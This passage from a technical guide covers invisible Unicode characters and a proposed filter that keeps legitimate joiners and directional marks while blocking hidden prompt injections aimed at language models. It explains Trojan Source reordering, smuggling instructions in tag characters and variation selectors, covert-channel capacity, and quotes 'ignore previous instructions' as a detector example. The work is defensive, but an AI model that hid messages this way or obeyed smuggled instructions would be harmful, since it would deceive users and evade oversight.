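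The change also affects email addresses. The same standard contains a profile that mail software can use to flag suspicious addresses. The profile allows only characters with the status "Allowed" before the @ sign, so software that applies it now flags an address with a Persian non-joiner there. The display name in quotation marks may contain one. A Persian company can therefore appear in inboxes under its correctly spelled name, but should leave the non-joiner out of its address to avoid the warning.

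The Consortium does not guarantee that a character's status will stay the same between versions. It lets implementers keep the old status for existing account names that contain a joiner, so those names remain valid. It also describes a "soft no" for new registrations, in which the system refuses a flagged name but lets the applicant appeal with more information.

*Unicode Identifiers and Syntax*, which defines the Unicode Consortium's basic syntax for identifiers, has allowed both joiners after the first character of an identifier since version 15.1 in 2023. The Consortium removed the old requirement governing their use and kept its context checks only in the security profile. A programming language that adopts the basic syntax unchanged therefore accepts a joiner almost anywhere in a name.

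A participant in a discussion of C++ was surprised that joiners were allowed by default, having expected programming languages to opt in to them. In *UAX Profiles*, Leroy (2024), who co-edits the syntax standard, gave two reasons for the default. Modern languages such as Persian need joiners for correct spelling. Excluding them would also gain little security, because the basic syntax has always included 260 variation selectors, which have a visible effect even more rarely than joiners do. The Consortium has promised never to remove characters from the set that the basic syntax allows.

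Leroy's security argument holds for a language that adopts the syntax unchanged. Such a language's tools already need to handle invisible characters, and the test for confusable strings does this by deleting them from the copies it compares. The argument is weaker for a language that excludes all default-ignorable characters from identifiers, as the Consortium advises for general-purpose identifiers without a special need, because joiners would be the only invisible characters allowed in them.

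*Unicode Source Code Handling*, the Consortium's standard for programming tools, relies on diagnostics here, such as the warning about a stray non-joiner after waw in "update". A warning that points to the invisible character lets the programmer fix it, while a compiler that silently deleted it would leave the source file wrong for other tools.

The defaults now differ widely from one system to another.

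| Rules | What happens to a joiner by default | Where a joiner can pass |
|---|---|---|
| IDNA2003 | Software deletes it | Nowhere |
| IDNA2008 | Software tests it and rejects the label if it fails | CONTEXTJ contexts |
| Root zone | The applicant cannot register the name | Nowhere |
| Basic identifier syntax since 15.1 | The system accepts it | Anywhere after the first character |
| Security profile since 15.0 | The system rejects it | A1, A2 and B, if the developers opt in |

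### Changes after version 17.0

Version 18.0 changed one of the three patterns. In version 17.0, the Unicode Consortium allowed vowel marks on both sides of the non-joiner:

```
A1 in version 17.0:   $LJ $T* ZWNJ $T* $RJ
A1 in version 18.0:   $LJ $T* ZWNJ $RJ
```

The old pattern accepted a vowel mark either before or after the non-joiner, so two identifiers could look alike and differ only in that order. The new pattern accepts the mark only before the non-joiner. The Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026) record this decision, made in July, and a plan to recommend the same order for Arabic and similar scripts in the main text of the standard.

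Asmus Freytag pointed out at the meeting that the new pattern departs from CONTEXTJ. Roozbeh Pournader, now an editor of the security standard, replied that the Indic conditions were already stricter. The committee kept the change and had the standard's wording corrected. Version 17.0 had called the two sets of conditions "similar", and version 18.0 explains that the Consortium's are more restrictive. The change will affect few domain names because registries have long restricted Arabic vowel marks, as Freytag also noted.

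CONTEXTJ has not changed. The draft release notes in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) list no significant changes to UTS #46, which contains CheckJoiners. They do not mention the new A1 pattern because they predate the final text. In April the Consortium approved new guidance on the abuse of invisible characters, but that decision mainly concerns variation selectors and does not change the joiner patterns.

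Developers who copied A1 from version 17.0 or earlier can update it by deleting the second `$T*`. They should first check for stored usernames with a vowel mark after a non-joiner, since the new pattern rejects them. Moving the mark in front of the non-joiner makes such a name valid again but changes its stored code points, so a login system that compares code points exactly would no longer match the old spelling.

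## Rules for directional characters and variation selectors

Software can decide whether to keep a joiner by checking the characters next to it. This approach works less well for directional characters, because one paired control can reorder a whole line. The most detailed rules for directional characters come from programming, where an attack called Trojan Source exploited the difference between the stored and displayed order of characters in source code. Variation selectors are easier to check, because the Unicode Consortium publishes a list of every combination that has an effect.

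### Trojan Source

Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, hid directional controls in the comments and quoted strings of computer programs, where most languages accept any character. A compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, processes the characters in stored order, but a person who reviews the code sees them in display order. This is a shortened version of one of their attacks in the language Python:

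```
Stored      ''' subtract the amount, then [RLI]''' ;return
Displayed   ''' subtract the amount, then return; '''
```

The triple quotation marks enclose a description of what the function does. On screen, "return" seems to belong to the description, but in the stored text the description ends before it. Python therefore treats "return" as a command, and the function exits before subtracting any money. In the full example, a bank balance that should fall from 100 to 50 stays at 100. The trick works because nothing closes the isolate that RLI opens, so the isolate runs to the end of the line.

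Boucher and Anderson used bidi controls to build working attacks in twelve languages, including C, Java and SQL. In one, a security check looks like live code but is inside a comment and never runs. The controls survive copying and pasting, so an attacker could also plant them in sample code on a help forum.

### Forbidding the characters

Boucher and Anderson's simplest proposed defence is to ban directional controls in source code. A programmer who needs one in a message could write an escape sequence, a visible code such as `\u202B` that stands for the character. They acknowledge that a ban would hurt people who use the controls legitimately in comments, so they prefer a milder rule that forbids only controls left open at the end of a comment or string.

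An incomplete ban gives little protection. Before the paper appeared, the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, rejected embeddings and overrides but accepted isolates, and the attack worked with those.

GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 for unclosed controls and found them in 7,444, or about 7 in every million. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms, such as an embedding at the start of a file path or a badly formed string in a right-to-left language. The other 1.2% used similar techniques, though not always maliciously. Boucher and Anderson warn that these figures don't predict a high rate of false alarms for a compiler's check, and they expect the tools that inserted the unclosed controls to improve. A warning this rare would be little trouble for programmers. Automatic deletion would be harder to justify, because nearly every file it changed would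 be harmless.

Software makers responded in different ways. GCC, a widely used C compiler, now warns about suspicious directional controls by default, the Rust compiler reports an error, and GitHub shows a warning banner. The Java team said code editors should handle the problem.

### Why the Consortium advises against a ban

*Source Code Handling* (Davis, 2023) reports that the Consortium set up a working group on source code in early 2022 in response to these attacks. The resulting standard states that the solution "is not to forbid the directional formatting characters".

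Code can mislead a reader even if it contains no directional formatting characters. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an Ada loop that seems to run through the Hebrew alphabet. In the lines below, T stands for tav, the alphabet's last letter, and A for alef, its first.

```
Stored      range 'T' .. 'A'
Displayed   range 'A' .. 'T'
```

The stored range runs backwards, so Ada treats it as empty and the loop never runs.

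Directional marks alone can also make code misleading, and a rule about unclosed controls would miss them because they have no closing character. In Rust, `x << 8` multiplies x by 256, and `x >> 8` divides it by 256. Putting an RLM on each side of `<<` makes it look like `>>`.

Legitimate code also needs these characters, because without them a line that contains Hebrew or Arabic can become illegible in an error message or an email. Escape sequences don't solve this. If a programmer uses them to write the embedding around "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", the program prints the sentence correctly, but in the source code Google appears to be the subsidiary.

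The Consortium's alternative is to repair the display, either in the editor or in the file itself. The table compares a repaired file with the two bans.

| Example | Ban on paired controls | Ban on unclosed controls | Repair of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python attack | Rejects it | Rejects it | Reports an error |
| Rust operator between two RLMs | Misses it | Misses it | Removes the RLMs |
| Ada loop without invisible characters | Misses it | Misses it | Inserts marks that show the true order |
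| Arabic sentence in a closed embedding | Rejects it | Accepts it | Accepts it |

Despite the word "ban", the two sides partly agree. The Consortium also thinks a warning can be useful when a paired control affects text outside the comment or string that contains it.

### Repairing the display

An editor can prevent most of the confusion by laying out each part of a line, which the Consortium calls an atom, separately. A name, an operator, a number and a run of spaces are each one atom. A string has at least three, because its quotation marks are separate from its contents. The editor keeps the atoms in a fixed order and applies the Bidirectional Algorithm only inside each one, so Hebrew in one atom can't move the other atoms. Microsoft's Visual Studio and recent versions of Visual Studio Code do this, with a small difference for comments.

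Not reordering the text would be worse. The Consortium gives the example of an Arabic string that reads "forbidden father" but looks like a badly drawn "welcome" if an editor forces its letters to run left to right.

Laying out atoms separately helps only in editors that know the programming language. A terminal or an email program treats code as ordinary text, so the Consortium also specifies a procedure that changes the file:

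1. Split each line into atoms.
2. Delete every LRM and RLM from the spaces between the other atoms.
3. After an atom that ends in right-to-left text, insert an LRM at the first place where it doesn't change the program.
4. In a comment whose text may start from the right, insert FSI before the text. Add closing characters for anything left open, unless the comment runs to the end of the line.
5. Report an error if a string leaves a control open, or if the program's syntax allows no LRM where the order depends on one.

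The following Rust line is adapted from the standard. COUNT stands for a variable with a Hebrew name, and the RLM after it has no useful effect.

```
Stored      if x + COUNT[RLM] == 1 {
Displayed   if x + 1 == TNUOC {
```

The displayed condition looks like valid code that tests whether x plus 1 equals the count, but the program tests whether x plus the count equals 1.

The line's thirteen atoms are seven visible ones and the six spaces between them. Step 2 deletes the RLM because it belongs to the space after COUNT. Step 3 inserts an LRM before that space because COUNT ends in a Hebrew letter.

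```
Stored      if x + COUNT[LRM] == 1 {
Displayed   if x + TNUOC == 1 {
```

The line now displays correctly even in a program that knows nothing about Rust.

The procedure sometimes inserts a mark that the line doesn't yet need. `COUNT := x` displays correctly without one, but if a programmer later changes it to `COUNT := 1 + x`, the line appears as `1 =: TNUOC + x`. An LRM after COUNT prevents this.

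Comments and strings get different treatment because a comment has no effect on what a program does. In a comment, the tool can add the missing closing characters itself:

```
Before      /* FIX */
After       /*[FSI] FIX [PDI][LRM]*/
```

Adding a character to a string would change the program's data, so the tool reports the problem and leaves the string alone. It also only reports the Python attack, because the description in that attack is technically a string.

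Running the procedure twice gives the same result as running it once, so a project can apply it to every change. It works only in languages that allow marks between atoms, and it can't correct the display of escape sequences. It can also miss an error when a string contains an unmatched bracket. The standard reports no trial on a large body of real code, so it is unclear how often programmers would have to fix a line by hand.

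### Email display names

Email software can't split a sender's name into atoms, but it can detect where the name ends. In an address such as `"Joey" <joe@example.com>`, the part in quotation marks is the display name. A paired bidi control in the display name can reorder the address that follows.

```
Stored      "joey[RLO]" <joe@example.com>
Displayed   "joey<moc.elpmaxe@eoj> "
```

Under the Unicode Consortium's email profile, a display name may contain LRM, RLM and ALM but no paired controls. A Hebrew company name ending in an exclamation mark can therefore keep the directional mark that puts the punctuation on the correct side. The part of the address before the @ sign must not contain any directional characters.

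Mail software can respond to a name that breaks these rules by underlining the address as suspicious or removing the offending characters from the display name. The profile doesn't require it to reject the name. The Consortium says the rules can't fully prevent a right-to-left name from mixing with the address on screen, and suggests that software isolate each part when displaying them.

The profile allows no more than four nonspacing marks in a row in a display name, and no mark may directly follow an identical one. Variation selectors are nonspacing marks, so a Japanese name with one selector after an ideograph passes, but a long run of selectors that hides a message fails. An attacker could still put up to four different selectors after each visible letter.

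### Domain names

Neither directional characters nor variation selectors can affect a domain name, but the two main standards enforce this differently. Under IDNA2008, RFC 5892 disallows both, along with every other default-ignorable character except the two joiners. UTS #46, which browsers generally follow, also rejects directional characters but deletes variation selectors before lookup.

| Character in a web address | IDNA2008 | UTS #46 |
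|---|---|---|
| Directional mark or paired control | Rejects the name | Rejects the name |
| Variation selector | Rejects the name | Deletes the selector |

A link that contains a red heart, stored as 2764 FE0F, leads to the same site as one with a plain heart. Likewise, two families whose names differ only by a selector after 邊 can't have separate addresses.

Without directional marks, domain names need another way to keep their order clear. Two different names can otherwise look identical, as in this example with Hebrew letters as capitals:

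```
Stored      abc.1DEF        Displayed   abc.1FED
Stored      abc.DEF1        Displayed   abc.1FED
```

RFC 5893, the part of IDNA2008 on right-to-left names, prevents this by restricting the visible characters. If any label in a domain name is right-to-left, no label in that name may begin with a digit, so the first of these names is invalid. A Hebrew label can't contain English letters either. This excludes pairs like Davis's example of program variables, where "A, alef, 1" and "A, 1, alef" look the same.

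These restrictions have a cost. For example, a Hebrew shop whose name begins with "24" has to choose another address.

### Three lists of variation sequences

A variation selector changes the look of a character only if the combination is on one of three lists maintained by the Unicode Consortium:

- Standardised sequences, in the file `StandardizedVariants.txt`, include mathematical symbols and the older shapes of Chinese characters that normalisation would otherwise remove.
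- Emoji sequences, in `emoji-variation-sequences.txt`, choose between the coloured and plain styles.
- Ideographic sequences, in `IVD_Sequences.txt`, are the registered shapes in the Ideographic Variation Database.

A program can use the three files together as an allowlist. It looks up each selector with the character before it and treats the selector as effective only if the pair is listed. The table applies this test to two examples from the Consortium's source code standard and several from earlier sections.

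| Sequence | Description | List | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22DA FE00 | The symbol ⋚ with a slanted equals sign | Standardised | Pass |
| 002B FE00 | A plus sign with the same selector | None | Fail |
| 795E FE00 | The older shape of 神 | Standardised | Pass |
| 2764 FE0F | Red heart | Emoji | Pass |
| 908A E0109 | A registered shape of 邊 | Ideographic | Pass |
| 24DC FE0F | Circled small m with an emoji selector | None | Fail |

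A rule for variation selectors has to check the preceding character, because U+FE00 is valid after ⋚ but not after the plus sign. This check also rejects a circled lowercase m followed by a variation selector, which is a harmless result of converting text to lower case.

The three files cover only the effects that the Consortium has approved. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes another use of variation selectors. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where digital content comes from, includes a method for storing this information invisibly in plain text by representing each byte as one of 256 variation selectors. The method is a response to concern about AI-generated content, and Constable and Hadley suggest that the EU's AI Act, which requires machine-readable marking of such content, may have made it more urgent.

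Constable and Hadley say that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation sequences. A filter based on the three lists would delete the record of origin, so any copy made from the filtered version would lack it, though a model could still understand the text. Keeping all such runs of selectors would be risky, because an attacker can encode instructions in the same way.

### When a list is out of date

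A sequence that fails validation can become valid in a later version of Unicode or the Ideographic Variation Database. A filter using a 2024 copy of the database would delete the selectors of the CAAPH collection, which was added in 2025. Entries in the database are permanent, so the only error an old copy can cause is rejecting newer sequences.

Software often takes its Unicode data from a shared library, which adds a delay. The Unicode Consortium's library, ICU, moved to Unicode 18 in October 2026 (Unicode Consortium, 2026), a month after that version's release. Products that rely on it can take longer.

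In their proposal on misplaced characters, Freytag and colleagues deal with this by separating two kinds of failure:

| Kind | Example | What software should display |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned sequence | A suitable character and a selector that are not on any list | The character as usual, with the selector invisible |
| Misplaced selector | A selector at the start of a text, after a line break or after another selector | The box for a missing glyph |

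An unassigned sequence may become valid later, so software that doesn't recognise it should display it like a sequence it doesn't support. A selector is misplaced if there is no suitable character before it. Control characters, most accents and other selectors are unsuitable, and adding a new sequence to a list doesn't make them suitable.

This distinction works well for display, because a program that ignores a selector today can support it after an update, while a deleted selector is permanently lost. But a filter that keeps every unassigned sequence lets attackers hide a lot of data. If they put one selector after each visible character and used the same coding as C2PA, a page of 1,000 suitable characters could hide 1,000 bytes, enough for several paragraphs of English instructions.

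### Making invisible characters visible

An editor can show invisible characters without deleting them, and the Consortium recommends an option to do this for all default-ignorable characters. The standard suggests symbols for this purpose. They must not disturb the text, because a visible box between two Persian letters could change the letter shapes that the non-joiner controls.

| Character | Suggested symbol |
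|---|---|
| Non-joiner | A thin vertical bar drawn over the text |
| Joiner | The same bar with a small x on top |
| Variation selector | An outline around the affected character |
| LRM | ↱ |
| RLM and ALM | ↰ |
| Paired controls | Their abbreviations, such as RLE or PDF |

The symbols for joiners, selectors and marks take up no space in the line. Paired controls get a more prominent label because they are less common and a mistake in one can affect a longer stretch of text. The editor has to isolate each label so its English letters don't reorder the text. It places the label before an opening character and after a closing one.

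Persian text can contain many non-joiners, and showing a symbol at each one would be a nuisance. The Consortium therefore prefers that editors hide the symbol where an invisible character has its expected effect. An editor that follows this advice marks a joiner inside the English word "finland" but not the one in the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka. It outlines a plus sign followed by U+FE00 but leaves ⋚ with the same selector unmarked.

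## A context-aware filter for text that a model reads

An input filter for a model can run the same tests that a code editor uses to mark only misplaced invisible characters, then act on the results. These tests cover most of the decisions the filter needs to make. Filtering is harder, though, because emails and web pages mix all the families of invisible characters, and often nobody is there to read a warning.

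### Four actions

| Action | What happens to the character | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | It stays | The character has its expected effect |
| Flag | It stays, and a log records it | The character may be legitimate, but no rule confirms it |
| Escape | A visible label such as [RLO] replaces it | It makes the displayed text differ from the stored text |
| Delete | It goes, and a log records its position | It has no expected effect |

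If the filter escaped a hidden message as a row of code point labels, the model could decode the message from them. The filter should therefore replace a long run of invisible characters with one note that gives only the number removed. The labels contain English letters, which can reorder an Arabic line, so a program that shows filtered text to people should isolate the labels.

### The procedure

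1. Save the original text and work on a copy. Treat it as whole code points, and replace each unpaired surrogate with U+FFFD.
2. Find every default-ignorable character. If there are none, pass the text on unchanged.
3. Compare emoji with the Unicode Consortium's test file, ignoring U+FE0F on both sides. Keep the joiners, selectors and tags inside each match. Flag a joiner between two emoji that do not form a listed sequence.
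4. Replace any other run of more than eight invisible characters with a note of the number removed, and flag the document.
5. Delete all remaining tag characters.
6. Keep a variation selector if one of the three official lists contains it with the character before it, unless that character is a digit, hash sign or asterisk. Keep a Mongolian selector after a Mongolian letter. Delete the other selectors.
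7. Match the paired directional controls in each paragraph. Delete a closing character that closes nothing, and flag an opening character that nothing closes. Escape both halves of an override that reverses letters. Delete any other pair if the display order is the same without it.
8. Delete a directional mark if the display order is the same without it.
9. Keep a zero width space inside Thai, Lao, Khmer, Myanmar or Japanese writing, and a combining grapheme joiner between two combining marks. Delete everything else that remains, apart from joiners and non-joiners.
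10. Reduce each run of identical joiners or non-joiners to one. Keep it if it meets condition A1, A2 or B from the Unicode Consortium's security standard, or one of the extra contexts described below. Delete the others.
11. Count the invisible characters that are left. If there are far more than usual for the script, hold the document for a reviewer.

The filter checks joiners near the end because their rules depend on the neighbouring characters. In the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", a stray zero width space between the virama and the non-joiner would make the non-joiner fail condition A2. Step 9 removes the space first, so the non-joiner passes.

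Step 10 reduces runs to one character for a similar reason. If someone presses the non-joiner key twice in the Persian word for "update", neither non-joiner has a connecting letter on both sides. A filter that tested them separately would delete both and turn the word into the name Behrooz.

Step 6 makes an exception for digits because a filter that relied on the official lists alone would accept a selector after every digit in a spreadsheet. According to the Unicode Consortium, digits, the hash sign and the asterisk have emoji variation sequences because they are the first characters of keycap emoji. Step 3 has already kept the real keycaps, so step 6 can delete the remaining selectors.

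For steps 7 and 8, the software runs the Bidirectional Algorithm with and without the characters it is testing. It often does not know the paragraph direction, so it should test both directions and keep the characters if removing them changes the result in either one. For example, an LRM after the exclamation mark in "Hello!" does nothing in an English paragraph, but in a Hebrew chat window it keeps the exclamation mark at the right-hand end. The software also has to remove marks one at a time, because two marks can each be redundant only while the other is there, and deleting both would change the line.

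A model should be able to see some characters, such as the override in step 7. If a phone number sits inside a left-to-right override, no letters change order, so the filter keeps the override. If someone stored "olleh" so that readers see "hello", the model receives "[RLO]olleh[PDF]" and can tell that the display was different.

This procedure should not include the normalisation that the Unicode Consortium requires for identifiers, because normalising prose would replace the older shape of 神 when that shape has its own code point. The procedure also does not correct the display order of program code. Step 8 keeps the two RLMs that make the Rust operator `<<` look like `>>`, because they change the display. The model reads the stored operator correctly, but a person reviewing the same code needs the Consortium's separate procedure for source files.

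The filter should add little computing time for most text. The Unicode Consortium says software rarely needs to test its joiner conditions, because joiners are rare in identifiers. Joiners are much more common in Persian prose, but each joiner test checks only a few neighbouring characters. The display-order tests are slower because they process a whole paragraph.

### Two test texts

The first text is the passage used earlier to compare the four published kinds of rule. The second is the English sentence "Please send the report to Anna by Friday." with 17 stray characters added.

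| Item | Invisible characters | Deciding step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian "update" | 1 non-joiner | 10, condition A1 | Kept |
| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | 1 joiner | 10, condition B | Kept |
| Family emoji | 2 joiners | 3 | Kept |
| Arabic "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" | RLE and PDF | 7 | Kept |
| 邊 with selector U+E0109 | 1 selector | 6 | Kept |
| Flag of Scotland | 6 tags | 3 | Kept |
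| English "send" | 1 joiner between letters | 10 | Deleted |
| English "report" | 1 zero width space | 9 | Deleted |
| English "Anna" | 1 non-joiner between letters | 10 | Deleted |
| English "by" | U+FE0F after the y | 6 | Deleted |
| English "Friday" | 1 LRM between letters | 8 | Deleted |
| After the English full stop | 12 tags | 4 | Replaced by a note |

The filter keeps all 13 characters in the first text. The model receives the second as "Please send the report to Anna by Friday.[12 invisible characters removed]". This checks that the steps work together, but it is a weak test of accuracy because the rules were written for the examples in the passage.

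A single stray non-joiner in English text is not a sign of an attack. According to LibreOffice's bug list, Microsoft Word calls the character a "No-width optional break" and usually assigns Ctrl+Space to it, so someone can type one by accident. The procedure flags the document only because of the run of 12 tags, which has no such explanation.

### Contexts that identifier rules leave out

The conditions for identifiers do not cover teaching material, archaic words or religious texts, all of which people paste into a chat with a model.

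A common example is the marker for dates in the Islamic calendar. According to the Unicode Consortium, this *hijri* marker is the Arabic letter heh in its initial form. No letter follows heh to give it that form, so the writer types a joiner after it. There is no virama, so the joiner fails condition B. If a filter deletes the joiner, heh takes its isolated form and looks like an ordinary letter after the year.

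A rule for heh alone would be too narrow, and it is simpler to accept a joiner beside any single letter that can connect on that side. *Hijri calendar abbreviation for Urdu* (r12a, 2020) points out that Urdu does not use the Arabic letter heh, which leaves open how the Urdu Hijri marker should be stored. W3C's *Arabic & Persian Layout Requirements* (2025) describes the same need for a joiner in list counters and other abbreviations. A textbook may also show the medial form of ghain with a joiner on each side.

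Some abbreviations consist of several letters, each in its initial form. The W3C document recommends placing a joiner followed by a non-joiner between these letters. The joiner gives the first letter its connecting shape, and the non-joiner keeps the next letter from attaching to it. Because each character has the other as a neighbour, neither passes the identifier conditions. The filter therefore has to test the pair as a unit.

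The filter needs to be more permissive with Bengali, even in everyday prose, because the borrowed word "rash" has a joiner between ra and the hasant. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions* describes such spellings as rare. The filter can delete the same joiner after other consonants, where it has no effect.

The table lists proposed extra contexts. The last column is in bits of information. One bit is a choice between two possibilities, and an English letter normally takes eight bits to store.

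| Extra context | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Joiner beside a single cursive letter | Hijri marker, list counters, letters shown in isolation | Up to 2 bits per single letter, though the shape changes visibly |
| Joiner and non-joiner together between two connecting letters | Abbreviations in initial forms | A third choice at every connecting pair, also visible |
| Joiner between ra and a virama | Bengali "rash", grammatical forms in Braj Bhasha | 1 bit per cluster that begins with ra |
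| Joiner before a virama at the start of a word | The reduced ya shown by itself in a Bengali textbook | Almost nothing, because ordinary words do not begin this way |
| Joiner or non-joiner between a Bengali consonant and its vowel sign | The two shapes of "gu" and "hu" | Up to 1.6 bits per syllable, invisible if the font has only one shape |
| Vowel mark after a non-joiner in Arabic script, which condition A1 accepted in version 17.0 but no longer accepts in 18.0 | Older or fully marked texts | 1 bit per marked place, because the two orders look alike |
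| Non-joiner between f and f, i or l | German *Auflage* and similar words | 1 bit per pair, invisible in a font that does not fuse them |

The first four contexts are reasonable defaults because they either change what a reader sees or apply in few places. The others protect typography more than meaning, and a developer can switch them on for a publisher's proofs or a collection of old texts.

Ligature control in Arabic is harder for a filter to accept. According to the Unicode Consortium, a writer can put a joiner, a non-joiner and another joiner between two letters to prevent a fused glyph but keep the connecting stroke. The three characters have no visible effect if the font has no fused glyph for those letters, and a filter seldom knows the reader's font. Joiners at the edge of a longer group of letters are also harder to accept. The W3C document mentions their use in words split across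 the halves of a line of poetry and in exercises with blanked-out letters, which is a reason to allow them in a poetry archive or a school's documents.

Condition B accepts some teaching and historical material, including a Devanagari half-form shown by itself and the joiner in older Malayalam spellings such as *avan*, "he".

### How much an attacker can still hide

A context rule limits where an invisible character may appear, but an attacker can still encode data by choosing among the options the rule permits at each position. A position with n permitted options can carry log₂(n) bits.

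| Position | Options | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Any character followed by a freely chosen variation selector | 256 | 8 bits |
| Two connecting Persian letters, with or without a non-joiner | 2 | 1 bit |
| 龍, with one of its 12 registered sequences or no selector | 13 | 3.7 bits |
| An ideograph with no registered sequences | 1 | 0 bits |
| A digit, if the filter relied on the emoji list alone | 3 | 1.6 bits |
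| A digit under step 6 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Two English letters under steps 5 to 10, with the default contexts | 1 | 0 bits |

Suppose a Persian page has 2,000 letters and 1,200 pairs of neighbouring letters that connect. Without a filter, one variation selector after each letter could hide 2,000 bytes, or about 2,000 English letters. The procedure deletes all these selectors because the lists contain no Persian letters. The presence or absence of a non-joiner between each connecting pair could still encode 1 bit, for a total of 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes.

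Filling them would ruin the page, since about 600 words or parts of words would break where no Persian writer breaks them. If step 11 allows at most 60 non-joiners on a page of this length, the choice of 60 places out of 1,200 can still encode about 340 bits, or 42 English letters. A writer who also wants the page to be spelled correctly can encode far less.

So the density limit cuts the capacity by about two thirds or more, but a short instruction could still fit in theory. The developer has to set the limit from their own documents, because there is no published figure for the normal number of non-joiners per thousand letters. The model would also have to notice the pattern and decode it, which the models that Graves tested rarely did without hints or tools, even though the instructions were in simple, unbroken runs. A 12-character instruction took 96 zero-width characters, all between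 the first two words of the question. Step 4 removes a run of that length at once.

The procedure handles the zero width space least well. Between two Thai or Japanese characters, it normally changes nothing on the screen, so its presence or absence in each gap can encode one hidden bit. A filter could keep only those that match a dictionary's word boundaries, but writers often add the character where a dictionary would divide the text wrongly. Deleting every zero width space from the model's copy is acceptable when the model is summarizing the text, but not when it is editing a web page, where the filter has to rely on the density limit.

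### Existing filters

Some published code already takes context into account, though usually for one family of characters. UnicodeFYI's *Invisible Character Detection and Removal* contains a Python function with one setting that preserves joiners in emoji, which is on by default, and another that preserves the Persian non-joiner, which is off. With the second setting off, the function turns the Persian word for "update" into the name Behrooz. It has no setting for Indic scripts.

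trackr.live's *Unicode Tag Smuggling Is Prompt Injection With a Byte Signature* recommends detecting tag characters with a rule that exempts the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which it describes as almost the only source of false alarms. That is a fair judgement of a rule that checks exact code points, but not of every rule meant to detect tags.

Robust Intelligence (2024) published a rule for YARA, a tool that searches files for byte patterns. The rule raises an alarm when it finds more than ten sequences that begin with the bytes F3 A0. The flag of England or Scotland has six tags, so one flag passes, but a post with both has 12 and raises the alarm. Selectors from the Ideographic Variation Database begin with the same two bytes in UTF-8, so a Japanese register with 11 names like Watanabe in their registered shapes would also raise it. A threshold on run length, as in step 4, avoids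 both problems because a letter or a black flag interrupts each run.

None of these sources reports how often its rule affects harmless text, and no published study appears to have measured a context-aware filter's false positives on ordinary documents in Persian, Sinhala, Hebrew or Japanese. The nearest figures come from other tasks. In GitHub's search for unclosed directional controls, 98.8% of the results were false alarms, and Shill and Nandi's thorough cleaning altered 15% of English documents that nobody had attacked.

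A developer can measure this without attack data by running the filter over clean documents in each language and counting those it changes, with a separate count of changes that a reader of the language considers harmful. If the filter harms none of 3,000 clean documents, the true rate of harm is probably below 0.1%. The sample should include textbooks, poetry and old spellings, because a sample of news articles would miss most of the contexts in the previous table.

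### Checking a stripped copy

A filter can search text without changing it. The Unicode Consortium's test for confusable names, for example, strips only temporary copies. The Consortium likens the result to a hash code, which software computes from a string only for comparison. The result can change between Unicode versions, so software should recompute it instead of storing it.

An injection detector can work the same way:

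1. Make one copy without any default-ignorable characters, and a second in which ordinary letters replace the tag characters that mirror them.
2. Run the detector on the original and on both copies.
3. Hold the document if a suspicious phrase appears in a copy but not in the original.

The second copy is necessary because deleting tags also deletes the evidence. A phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" that becomes readable only after this treatment has hardly any innocent explanation. The Persian and Sinhala words in the copies may be wrong, but nobody reads the copies. Shill and Nandi mention a related design for recognising AI-written text, in which a classifier takes the difference between the raw and cleaned versions as an input.

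The detector recognises only the phrases or patterns it has learned, in the languages it covers, and it cannot read a message encoded in joiners in either copy. The model also still receives the unstripped original. A stripped copy is therefore useful alongside the procedure but is a poor replacement for it.

The reverse arrangement gives the model the cleaned copy and leaves the source files unchanged. *CodeSentinel* (2026), a defence against instructions hidden in program code, does this by default, editing only the stretches that its detector flags as suspicious. A stricter mode rejects edits that break the code's syntax, but the paper does not claim that the cleaned copy always keeps the original meaning. The detector's F1 score averaged 0.80 across six kinds of attack, against 0.70 for the next best method, so it still makes a fair number of mistakes. The attacks include misleading names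 and comments, which a character filter would not catch.

If an agent edits a cleaned copy of a file and writes that copy back, the file loses its directional marks, even if the filter left the original intact. To prevent this, the editing tool has to record where each character of the copy came from and apply only the agent's changes to the original. In the earlier example of Hebrew subtitles, the tool would then replace one misspelled word and leave the marks in every other line unchanged.

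### Reviewers and quarantine

Developers can show suspicious characters to a person instead of deleting them. The Unicode Consortium warns against a related practice, highlighting every letter that resembles a basic Latin one, because it has "unacceptable false positive rates" in non-Latin scripts and users of those scripts would have to turn it off. Reviewers would probably also have to turn off a display that marked every non-joiner in a Persian contract. The display should mark only the characters that the procedure flagged, escaped or deleted.

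Quarantine holds the whole document back until someone has looked at it. trackr.live suggests checking for tags both when requests pass to the model and when documents enter a searchable collection. It is better to hold a document as it enters the collection, because no user is waiting for an answer then.

False alarms matter more in a filter that quarantines whole pages than in one that deletes a single character. Khodayari and colleagues found hidden instructions on about 8 per million web addresses. If a quarantine rule wrongly held 0.1% of pages, it would hold 1,000 per million, or more than 100 harmless pages for each one with an instruction of the kind they could detect. A failed joiner test is too weak a reason to quarantine a page, and a run of more than eight invisible characters, or a phrase that appears only in a stripped copy of the text, is a better one.

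### Limiting what the model can do

Some defences assume that a hidden instruction will occasionally get through. Graves suggests watching the code a model writes, because models with a code tool followed hidden instructions far more often, and their code usually contained recognisable steps for decoding Unicode characters. This check would also flag code written when a programmer asks for help with a filter like the one above. It makes more sense when the user asked for a summary of a web page, which needs no decoding.

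*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) examines 41 ways text can gain undue authority as it passes through a system built around a model. Its recommendation that applies to invisible characters is to treat anything the model decodes as untrusted until a separate check has classified it. It also recommends checks before the system accepts a plan, uses a tool or writes to its memory. The companion design for implementing these ideas has not yet been tested empirically.

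Metere's software for personal assistants filters characters with a fixed list that breaks Persian and Sinhala, but it has better protection at this later stage. Metere describes a queue in which actions wait for a person's approval, controls to pause or stop an agent, and a buffer that can undo a series of actions. These would limit the damage from a hidden instruction whichever characters carried it, so a developer who has them can accept the risk of keeping the non-joiners.

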